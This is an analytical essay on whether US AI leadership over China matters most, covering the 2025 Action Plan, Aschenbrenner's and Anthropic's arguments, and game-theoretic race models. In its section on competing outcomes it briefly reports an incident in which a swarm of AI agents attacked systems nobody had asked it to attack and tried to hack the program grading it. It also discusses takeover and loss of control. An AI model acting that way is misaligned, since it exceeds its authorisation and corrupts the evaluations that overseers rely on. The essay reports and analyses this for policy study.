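# US Leadership over China in AI: Is It What Matters Most, and Is the Choice Binary?

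## The claim and the four premises behind it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly American or Chinese, and US governments have explicitly aimed to stay ahead since at least February 2019, when President Trump signed an order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The most ambitious official version of that aim is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its epigraph, Trump argues that the country's security depends on reaching and holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compare the contest to the space race and write that the United States and its allies must win it. They argue that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".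 The same sentence on the government's *AI Action Plan* web page says "security" instead of "military".

These officials treat several goals as if they were one. A lead is how far ahead one country's best models are, and analysts usually give it as the number of months a follower needs to match them. Dominance is more than that: a lead so large and lasting that rivals cannot contest it. Having the largest ecosystem is different again, since it depends on customers, and a country could in principle have the most customers with the second-best models. The commentator Stefan Bauschard put the obvious questions in a post on the subject: lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? (Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, was writing about a company's version of the claim, but the questions fit the government's just as well.)

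Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, counted only three substantive references to China in the plan. She still concluded, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, that the whole document rests on the idea of a race with China as the main competitor.

### Two propositions

Describing AI as a race between the US and China combines two claims that need to be tested separately. The first is that people should judge AI policy mainly by whether it keeps the US ahead of China, so a chip rule or a safety law is good if it lengthens the American lead and bad if it shortens it. The second is that only two futures are possible, an American AI order and a Chinese one, so whatever weakens the American order strengthens the Chinese one.

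Trump expressed both ideas in September 2026, when a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

The leadership claim and the two-futures claim could each be true without the other. An official might rank American leadership first and still expect the two countries to end up roughly level, with most other governments buying from both. Someone else might accept that only the United States and China count and still think it worse for humanity to lose control of AI than for either country to come second. In practice, though, the two-futures claim gives the leadership claim much of its support. If there are only two futures and one is intolerable,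 avoiding it outranks almost everything else, and nobody needs to compare leadership with other goals.

The Action Plan makes the two-futures claim most plainly in its chapter on exports. The White House warns there that other countries will turn to US rivals if the United States fails to meet foreign demand for AI. It does not discuss countries that might mix suppliers or build their own systems. Companies make the claim too. *2028* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, sets out exactly two scenarios for that year. Hine criticises US policymakers for framing AI governance in "moralising binaries".

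### What the two countries compete over

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes skilled people, data, electricity and, above all, compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. By Hine's figures, the American company Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, while China mines roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals and processes 90 per cent. Each government therefore holds something the other needs. Washington uses its advantage through export controls, which are legal limits on selling named countries advanced chips and chipmaking tools, or giving them access to either.

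Controls on chips do not stop capabilities from spreading from the leading developers to followers. One way they spread is through open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has posted those numbers, it cannot withdraw them. Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of its ability without repeating all the work behind it. The White House wants American developers to publish leading open-weight models, because such models could become worldwide standards, but it also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

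A lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability if AI progress speeds up. In early 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the length of task an AI could finish on its own was doubling every seven months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a sign of exponential progress. If that length doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's systems can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. With a doubling time of seven months, a seven-month lag means a factor of two. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the same lag would mean a factor of four.

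### October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: it tightened the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just inside the limits.
- January 2025: Trump returned to office, revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and ordered the writing of an action plan.
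- July 2025: as part of a trade deal, the US government again let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China; the White House then published the Action Plan, and days later China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- May 2026: Anthropic published its two scenarios.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.
- Late September 2026: President Xi made a state visit to the United States, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
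- End of September 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 2 October 2026: The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) carried the president's refusal, despite the progress at the summit.
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.
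- 3 December 2026: senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how the company's chips may have reached China, the subject of McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### The four premises

For leadership to be the main outcome, four things have to be true.

1. A country can gain a lead and keep it.
2. The lead becomes economic and military power.
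3. Who leads decides how AI is governed and how safe it is.
4. Other outcomes matter less than leadership, or follow from it.

The argument depends on all four premises. If nobody can keep a lead, it is a poor target for policy, and if a lead never turns into power, it is mostly a matter of prestige. If the leader's identity made no difference to how AI is governed, leadership would still matter to Americans as a national interest, but it would not be a measure of whether AI policy was going well. And if some other outcome mattered more and did not depend on who was ahead, policy should be judged by that outcome. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

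The Action Plan gives two forecasts about whether a lead can last. The White House writes that America currently leads in data-centre construction, chip performance and models, and that it must turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance". It also calls the risks of American frontier models a likely "preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" soon, when explaining why the government should test those models for help with cyberattacks and weapons. Both forecasts can be right if the United States stays in front while each capability reaches China some time later. In that case the United States would repeatedly get a head start, but no capability would stay exclusively American. A head start is most valuable if the leader can use it to do something the follower cannot later undo. The evidence on how long a lead lasts comes from measurements of the gap between American and Chinese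 models, cases of capabilities spreading, and what has happened to Chinese developers under export controls. The measurements date quickly, and they describe past conditions that may not survive recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

How a lead in AI turns into power depends on how much power is meant. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a level of superiority that would let one actor impose its will on all others. Amadori and colleagues trace the reasoning of those who expect it. AI systems would take over AI research, so the leader's advantage would keep growing by itself. The leader would then use its systems to develop weapons, or cyber tools able to disable a rival's means of retaliation, and could neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. No country has held such a position through AI,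 so the case for it consists of argument and formal models. Formal models can show what rivals would do under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true.

The modest version of the claim, in which better AI means faster growth and a stronger army, can draw on history. But according to the White House's own plan, the bottleneck is not necessarily the availability of models but their "limited and slow adoption", above all in large, established organisations. A country with slightly worse models could be better at using them across its economy, government or armed forces. Bauschard gives a longer list of things that the race story pushes into the background: manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, minerals, alliances and logistics. The relevant evidence comes from past technologies and current adoption figures.

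The premise about governance contains two claims. One is that the leader writes the rules others follow, which is what the White House means by setting global standards. The other is that American AI will be safer, or freer, than Chinese AI. The record of US policy complicates a strong version of the premise, because American leadership has not meant one way of governing AI. Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. Hine describes "American values", as US officials use the phrase, as ill-defined and more of a weapon against China than a policy. A defender can reply that American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can reverse a policy they dislike, and that this ability is what is worth protecting. That is a serious argument about political systems, but it does not settle whose models are safer this year. Safety tests of American and Chinese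 models, and the conduct of the companies, are more direct evidence on that question than official statements, which record what governments want others to believe about their intentions.

### The outcomes that compete with leadership

Five other outcomes could matter most. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident from the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading it. Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect the first country with superintelligent AI to dominate also assume that its operators can keep the system under control. Without that assumption, neither country wins the race,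 and there is a third possible future in which neither government is in charge.

Misuse by small groups is another risk. The White House warns that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to synthesise dangerous pathogens, and it proposes that federally funded laboratories buy genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Whether that safeguard works does not depend on which country leads in AI, and it would have to work against misuse of American models too.

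Even if a country wins, power might become concentrated at home, since tools that intimidate a foreign rival might also be used against a government's own citizens. The competition could also lead to war before either side wins. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to sabotage or attack before that happens. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a proponent of American superiority, who wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid such last-ditch attempts. Finally, the benefits of AI might not be widely shared. The White House promises that AI will complement American workers and not replace them, but if that proved wrong, the United States could lead the world in AI while most of its people were worse off.

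People give two arguments for putting leadership above these outcomes, and they often switch between them. The first is that loss of control or war would be bad, but a Chinese lead would be worse. The second is the causal claim that winning takes care of the other problems. Trump used the second in Ireland, where he said that winning would help to address AI's risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took neither argument quite so far, and wanted "some guardrails" as well as the lead.

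Amodei's position is harder to classify. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause, meaning a halt to training or releasing more capable models, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead wants pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He would keep the export controls while seeking an understanding with China. If that combination works, leadership and safety are separate goals that a government can trade off or pursue together.

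No measurement can settle which outcome matters most, because the ranking depends partly on values. The causal claim is easier to test. Researchers can use formal models of whether a longer lead makes a developer more careful, and they can examine the events of 2026. That year, the head of a leading American AI company argued for slowing down, and Washington opened a hotline with Beijing weeks before it tightened the chip rules again.

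## Arguments that a lead would be decisive, and replies

The idea that being first in AI could be decisive predates the current rivalry with China. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as technological and other advantages great enough to give a project "complete world domination". Later versions of the argument are about countries rather than machines, and about a head start of one or two years rather than world domination.

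### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner

Bostrom's reasoning depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on his book, he distinguishes a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. At some point during the takeoff, the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. A six-month lead matters little if the takeoff lasts thirty years, because rivals reach each stage half a year later and can copy, bargain or interfere in the meantime. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. Bostrom thought a lead of months could be enough for the leader to stop competing projects and establish a "singleton",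 a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* extends the argument to slower takeoffs. Technological leads of roughly four months to three years are common, and a leader in AI research might keep one for a few years, which could be long enough to be decisive. The Industrial Revolution seems to count against this, since it gave nobody control of the world. The essay's explanation is that a lead is decisive only while it stays secret. Rivals in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas a single company can keep its ideas secret for the short time a takeoff lasts.

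Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, added dates and countries to the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extended trends in compute and algorithms to predict AI that could do any remote worker's job by about 2027. Companies could use millions of copies to do AI research, perhaps at 10 to 100 times human speed, so that a decade of progress would take less than a year. The resulting superintelligence would then work on everything else, including weapons.

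In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead could be. He estimates the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He argues that if superintelligence packs a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and in a very fast takeoff a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would disable launchers, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile.

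The Gulf War shows only that a lead of decades can win a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons. The claim that two calendar years could amount to decades of military technology rests entirely on the forecast about automated research, as does the claim about submarines. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on a network, so they would be hard to reach with cyberattacks.

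Aschenbrenner also sees a non-military use for a lead. He thinks developers may need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure they can control what they are building. A two-month lead would be too short for that. With a two-year lead, developers could pause, and once China saw that it could not win, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for common safety rules. This argument is better than the military one because it holds even if the lead never produces dominance. But it assumes that the leader would use its lead for caution rather than to get further ahead.

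He acknowledges that poor secrecy could undermine the lead. He credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress, thinks that American companies' poor security makes theft almost trivial, and writes that a thief could pass on the basic recipe "in a one-hour call". He therefore warns that the United States was about to lose the lead it had.

### Amodei's two worlds

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 per cent, and people asked whether export controls had failed. Dario Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

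Amodei wrote that a model's ability rises smoothly with the compute used to train it, and that better algorithms keep getting more out of each chip. His team had put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about 1.68 times in 2020, and by 2025 he guessed that it was about four times. He argued that companies spend these savings on smarter models, so a cheap model does not reduce the demand for chips. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. The world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides, if China could get the chips, and unipolar, at least for a while, if it could not. He was unsure how long a unipolar world would last, but because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

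He added that a bipolar world might not stay balanced. Even with models as good as China's, the United States could fall behind, because China has a large industrial base and could put more talent, money and attention into military uses. This is an odd point for him to make, because if China could win from parity by using AI better, model quality would not decide the contest.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

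In May 2026 Anthropic, Amodei's company, developed the two worlds into two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American policymakers have closed the gaps in the export controls, made distillation harder and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Chinese firms hardly compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, which gives it a bigger market and a bigger coalition to write the rules. The coalition in turn strengthens the lead. Beijing also has more reason to cooperate on AI governance.

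In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China has spread them through its economy and armed forces more effectively than the Americans have spread theirs. Chinese military hackers have broken into critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres serve lower-cost markets with models that are second-tier but good enough.

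American companies have the best models in both of the paper's futures, although Anthropic's post announcing the paper imagines Chinese firms overtaking them. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the actual American lead at several months or more, so the paper's bad scenario is close to the present in model quality. The scenario is bad mostly because of how each country uses its models and who buys them. Neither future includes a large AI accident or a group of countries with their own systems, and the paper has no middle case in which a modest American lead continues.

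Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, meaning political stability while the economy changes. It ranks intelligence first because it expects better models to drive the other three. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply, which is roughly what happens in its second scenario.

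Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects an endless contest for advantage. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives time to write rules, patch software and bargain, but is far from decisive in Bostrom's sense unless it grows. Anthropic thinks the lead will grow because more chips allow more experiments, more experiments turn up better algorithms, and AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would benefit from the policies it recommends, so its claim that the lead will grow deserves particular scrutiny.

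### What a lead is worth in efficiency

A lead in months can also be expressed as a lead in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth of the compute to reach the same level of ability a year later. If two countries have the same chips and one has methods *L* months ahead of the other's, the leader gets about 6^(L/12) times as much out of each chip.

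The last column of the table applies that ratio to an illustrative curve from Amodei's essay. On that curve, each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 percentage points to the share of important coding tasks a model solves, from 20 per cent at $1 million to 60 per cent at $100 million.

| Lead | Efficiency ratio | Extra coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | about 8 points |
| 12 months | 6 | about 16 points |
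| 24 months | 36 | about 31 points |

On this curve, the model of a country 24 months ahead solves about 31 more coding tasks in every hundred, so the lead does not make the country 36 times as powerful. The country also still has to put the model to use in factories, laboratories and armies. Power also depends on thresholds, since a country that is behind does not need the best missiles if it has enough to deter an attack.

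Thresholds can also make a small lead matter a great deal, if the leader is first to build a model that can break into other countries' systems. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it, which would have been a real advantage until American defenders caught up.

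The ratios in the table also hold only if the follower learns nothing from the leader. If each new method reaches the follower after three months, through a published paper, a hired researcher or theft, the ratio is 6^(3/12), or about 1.6, whether the leader's models are six months ahead or twenty-four. Amodei expected learning to go in both directions, with American laboratories adopting whatever efficiency tricks DeepSeek had found first.

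Chips are harder to copy than ideas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a Stanford scholar and former Pentagon official, estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would take about 13 months to make up for having a seventh of the chips. This is the best support for Anthropic's case, because the lead in chips would survive even if every method leaked. The 13-month figure is rough because neither country puts all its chips into one project. Chinese models seem to trail by less than that, and Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for the difference.

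### Does a lead compound?

A steady lead does not compound by itself. If efficiency grows sixfold a year in both countries, a country with a 12-month lead is six times as efficient as its rival now and will still be six times as efficient in a decade. Arbel and Tokson write that a lasting advantage from recursive self-improvement would require exponential growth, but exponential growth at the same rate in both countries only keeps this ratio constant. For the ratio to grow, growth has to speed up as the AI improves, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. The ratio between the leader and a follower a year behind on the same path then increases every month until the leader reaches some limit.

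If good ideas get harder to find, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's shrinks over time. Suppose efficiency grows with the square of the time spent on research. A leader with a one-year head start is then four times as efficient as a follower who has worked for one year, but only about 1.2 times as efficient as one who has worked for ten.

Which case applies depends mostly on whether automated researchers need more chips. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner admitted that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back. He thought multiplying research labour by 100,000 would still speed up progress tenfold, because the AI researchers would waste less and choose their experiments better. He also acknowledged that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which he thought would probably cause a delay of a year or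 two.

His concession creates a problem for Anthropic. The company argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so it expects America's advantage in chips to produce a lead in algorithms. But the more research depends on compute, the less it can be accelerated by adding AI systems that do research. If compute is the bottleneck, the American lead is fairly safe but grows slowly. If AI can do the research without much compute, the takeoff could be very fast, but chips would protect the leader less, and a stolen copy of the AI would be nearly as useful to China as the original is to its owner. Anthropic's conclusion holds only if AI greatly accelerates research and having the most chips is still an advantage. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

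Arbel and Tokson expect the limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where Chinese developers may have the advantage. Aschenbrenner agrees at least about electricity. By his count, China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

Anthropic's paper gives little direct evidence on automated research. Its most striking figure is about software security. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But finding flaws in existing code differs from inventing a better way to train a model, and a repair is easier to check than a research result. If people have to check every result, research can go only as fast as they can check it.

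How much remains to be discovered is also a guess. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports that Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms could probably still become at least 100,000 times more efficient, because living things learn from far less data than current AI does. At the ordinary pace of sixfold a year, that would take more than six years. If automated researchers made all those gains in one or two years, the leader would reach the limit first, and the follower would then catch up unless the leader had used its time ahead to prevent that.

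### What the leader would be leading in

Kahl replies in *The Myth of the AI Race* that AI competition has several parts, and that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He separates the most advanced models, the chips and data centres, influence over which technology and standards the world uses, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, in which American firms keep the lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread slightly worse but much cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines. He thought the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China made this more likely. He already saw little difference between the two countries' best models for many everyday uses, such as translation, summaries and routine code.

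Kahl and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND had made a related argument earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They counted five races. Four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, and to build the technology that other countries run on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should want to avoid. They judged that the US led narrowly in the first and was in a much shakier position in the others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar view from the history of earlier technologies, in which spreading a technology through the economy mattered more than being first.

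Aschenbrenner writes that a country can be behind in stealth aircraft and make up for it with something else, but superintelligence would improve every other technology at once. If he is right, Kahl's domains are not separate. So the two disagree less about China than about how capable AI will become, and how soon. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman say that the right strategy depends on this question. If AI leads to superintelligence, they argue, even a narrow lead could be decisive and justify enormous spending at the frontier, but if progress is bounded and uneven, adoption deserves more of the money. They rightly treat the ease of catching up as a separate question, since a narrow lead is worth little if rivals can copy it in weeks.

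Scott Alexander allows for a similar exception in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. In a fast takeoff, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had nuclear fusion and starships. He is sceptical that this will happen while compute is the limiting resource. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is doubtful for a different reason. In a Lowy Institute piece, he says China is behind, but not by years.

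Supporters of racing seldom specify how large the lead would have to be. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, breaks their case into four claims: that an AI able to give a country a decisive advantage is possible; that it would be good for the United States to have one; that the United States can build it soon enough; and that trying to build it is still the best policy once other countries react. People usually argue about the last claim and take the other three for granted. He also distinguishes being much more powerful than an opponent from having a decisive advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not get the political outcome it wanted in either.

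Mateusz's most extreme example is North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The example is weaker than it looks because, as he partly admits, no modern state has much to gain by subduing them. The wars are better evidence. A state can lose because it is unwilling to spend the money or sacrifice the other people's lives that victory would require, and better AI would reduce only some of those losses. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer China, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Aschenbrenner would answer that China would accept his deal because it could see that it had lost. But the deal still depends on the threat, and a smaller advantage would only improve the US negotiating position.

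### Three doctrines of what the first mover gains

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines, which disagree about what the winner of a race would get. The dominance doctrine, which includes Aschenbrenner's argument, holds that the winner would get nearly everything and could shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. They note that the winning state might still become unstable at home.

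The extinction doctrine largely accepts the same forecast about AI's speed and power but expects people to lose control of superintelligence. The country that built it first would then gain nothing, and the disaster would start there. The replacement doctrine, a looser group of views, expects AI to take over much or even most of human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others. The leading country would gain a strong industry but probably become more unequal. Leadership would be valuable, much as it is in other advanced industries, and governments could weigh it against safety or jobs.

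American leadership matters most only under the dominance doctrine, and only if one also believes that American dominance would be good. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that Aschenbrenner expects from automated research. Suppose also that, after it, there is an even chance of each of three things: that the developers can control the result, that their methods stay out of rivals' hands for long enough, and that the AI can neutralise a nuclear-armed state. The chance that anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage this way before 2029 is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. The chance of an explosion that nobody controls is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Both figures depend on the inputs, but a higher chance of an explosion raises them in the same proportion. Better methods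 of control raise the first figure and lower the second, and a longer lead helps with that only if the leader uses the time to work on control.

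## Formal models of two rivals

How much of its lead a country can use for safety work depends on what its rival does in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is the usual tool for such questions. A game theorist lists the players, their options and what each player gets from every combination of choices, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The conclusions follow strictly from the assumptions, so most disagreements about these models are about the assumptions.

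### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

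A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the other side winning. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. That is also the chance that its AI would work, so cutting corners to win is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gives up the chase when

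*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

| Gap Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
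| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The second row supports the case for a long American lead, and the third supports the case for better relations with China. Safety depends only on the ratio of the gap to the enmity, so doubling the gap raises safety as much as halving the enmity. A policy that widened the gap from 0.1 to 0.15 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 would leave safety at 0.2. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader is already taking every precaution, so a longer lead adds no safety.

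Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity appears in the condition above. If the United States is ahead, China's fear of an American victory limits how cautious the United States can be. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits would lower that fear if Beijing believed the offer, while promising "unchallenged" dominance would raise it. A follower that sees only two possible futures, and finds the other side's intolerable, has an *e* of 1, as in the last row.

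Capability and safety share a scale, so a gap of 1 is the head start that a follower could cancel by dropping every precaution. If dropping every precaution would save a developer ten months, a gap of 0.1 is one month, and the leader in the first row would need a five-month lead to be fully safe. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time dropping precautions would really save. The formula also assumes that developers know how risky their own systems are, and a leader who underestimated the risk would use less of its lead on safety.

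### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, and compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. With two teams, *e* = 1 and a maximum capability of 4, differences in skill usually matter more than cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then 23 per cent if capabilities are public, 8 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, a leader takes risks whenever it sees a rival close behind, whereas when they are private, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win.

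Private information can also be more dangerous than public information. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private information. The risk usually rises with more rivals. With public information, and with enmity and the maximum capability both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, so a world of many AI powers is not necessarily safer than a world of two.

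In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on a number, *m*, that sets how decisive a small difference is. When *m* is 2, a score 0.1 higher wins 55 per cent of the time. When *m* is 50, it wins 99 per cent of the time. They found that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when a tiny lead settles the race, so in other races public information is less risky than private information. They mention the atomic bomb as an example of how ignorance can affect a race. Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans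 would fail to build one.

American and Chinese developers can see much of each other's progress, because companies publish test scores and many Chinese models are open-weight. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result implies that this openness is mostly helpful if AI advances gradually. The openness might be dangerous if a lead of a few months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible.

### When a wider gap backfires

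A follower that is far behind may also take bigger risks, which the simple formula leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) likewise find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

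Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give enough detail to work out an example. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which carries none. A state that pauses can still win, so a "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a ban. The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of what a safe win is worth. For a follower facing a leader that pauses, pausing is the better choice if

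*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))*P*/0.15 − 1.

Here *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser (from 0 to 1), *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ is how uncertain the technology is. When σ is small, the stronger state almost always wins. Similar formulas cover the other cases. The table gives the lowest *C* at which each state would pause if the winner takes all (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1.

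| Capability gap | Leader, if follower pauses | Leader, if follower races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good, two equal rivals can settle on a mutual pause, but they could also get stuck in a race. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower always races because racing gives it a 38 per cent chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in a mutual race and zero in a mutual pause. A lead therefore makes the leader more careful and the follower less careful, and whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the two would have agreed to pause as equals.

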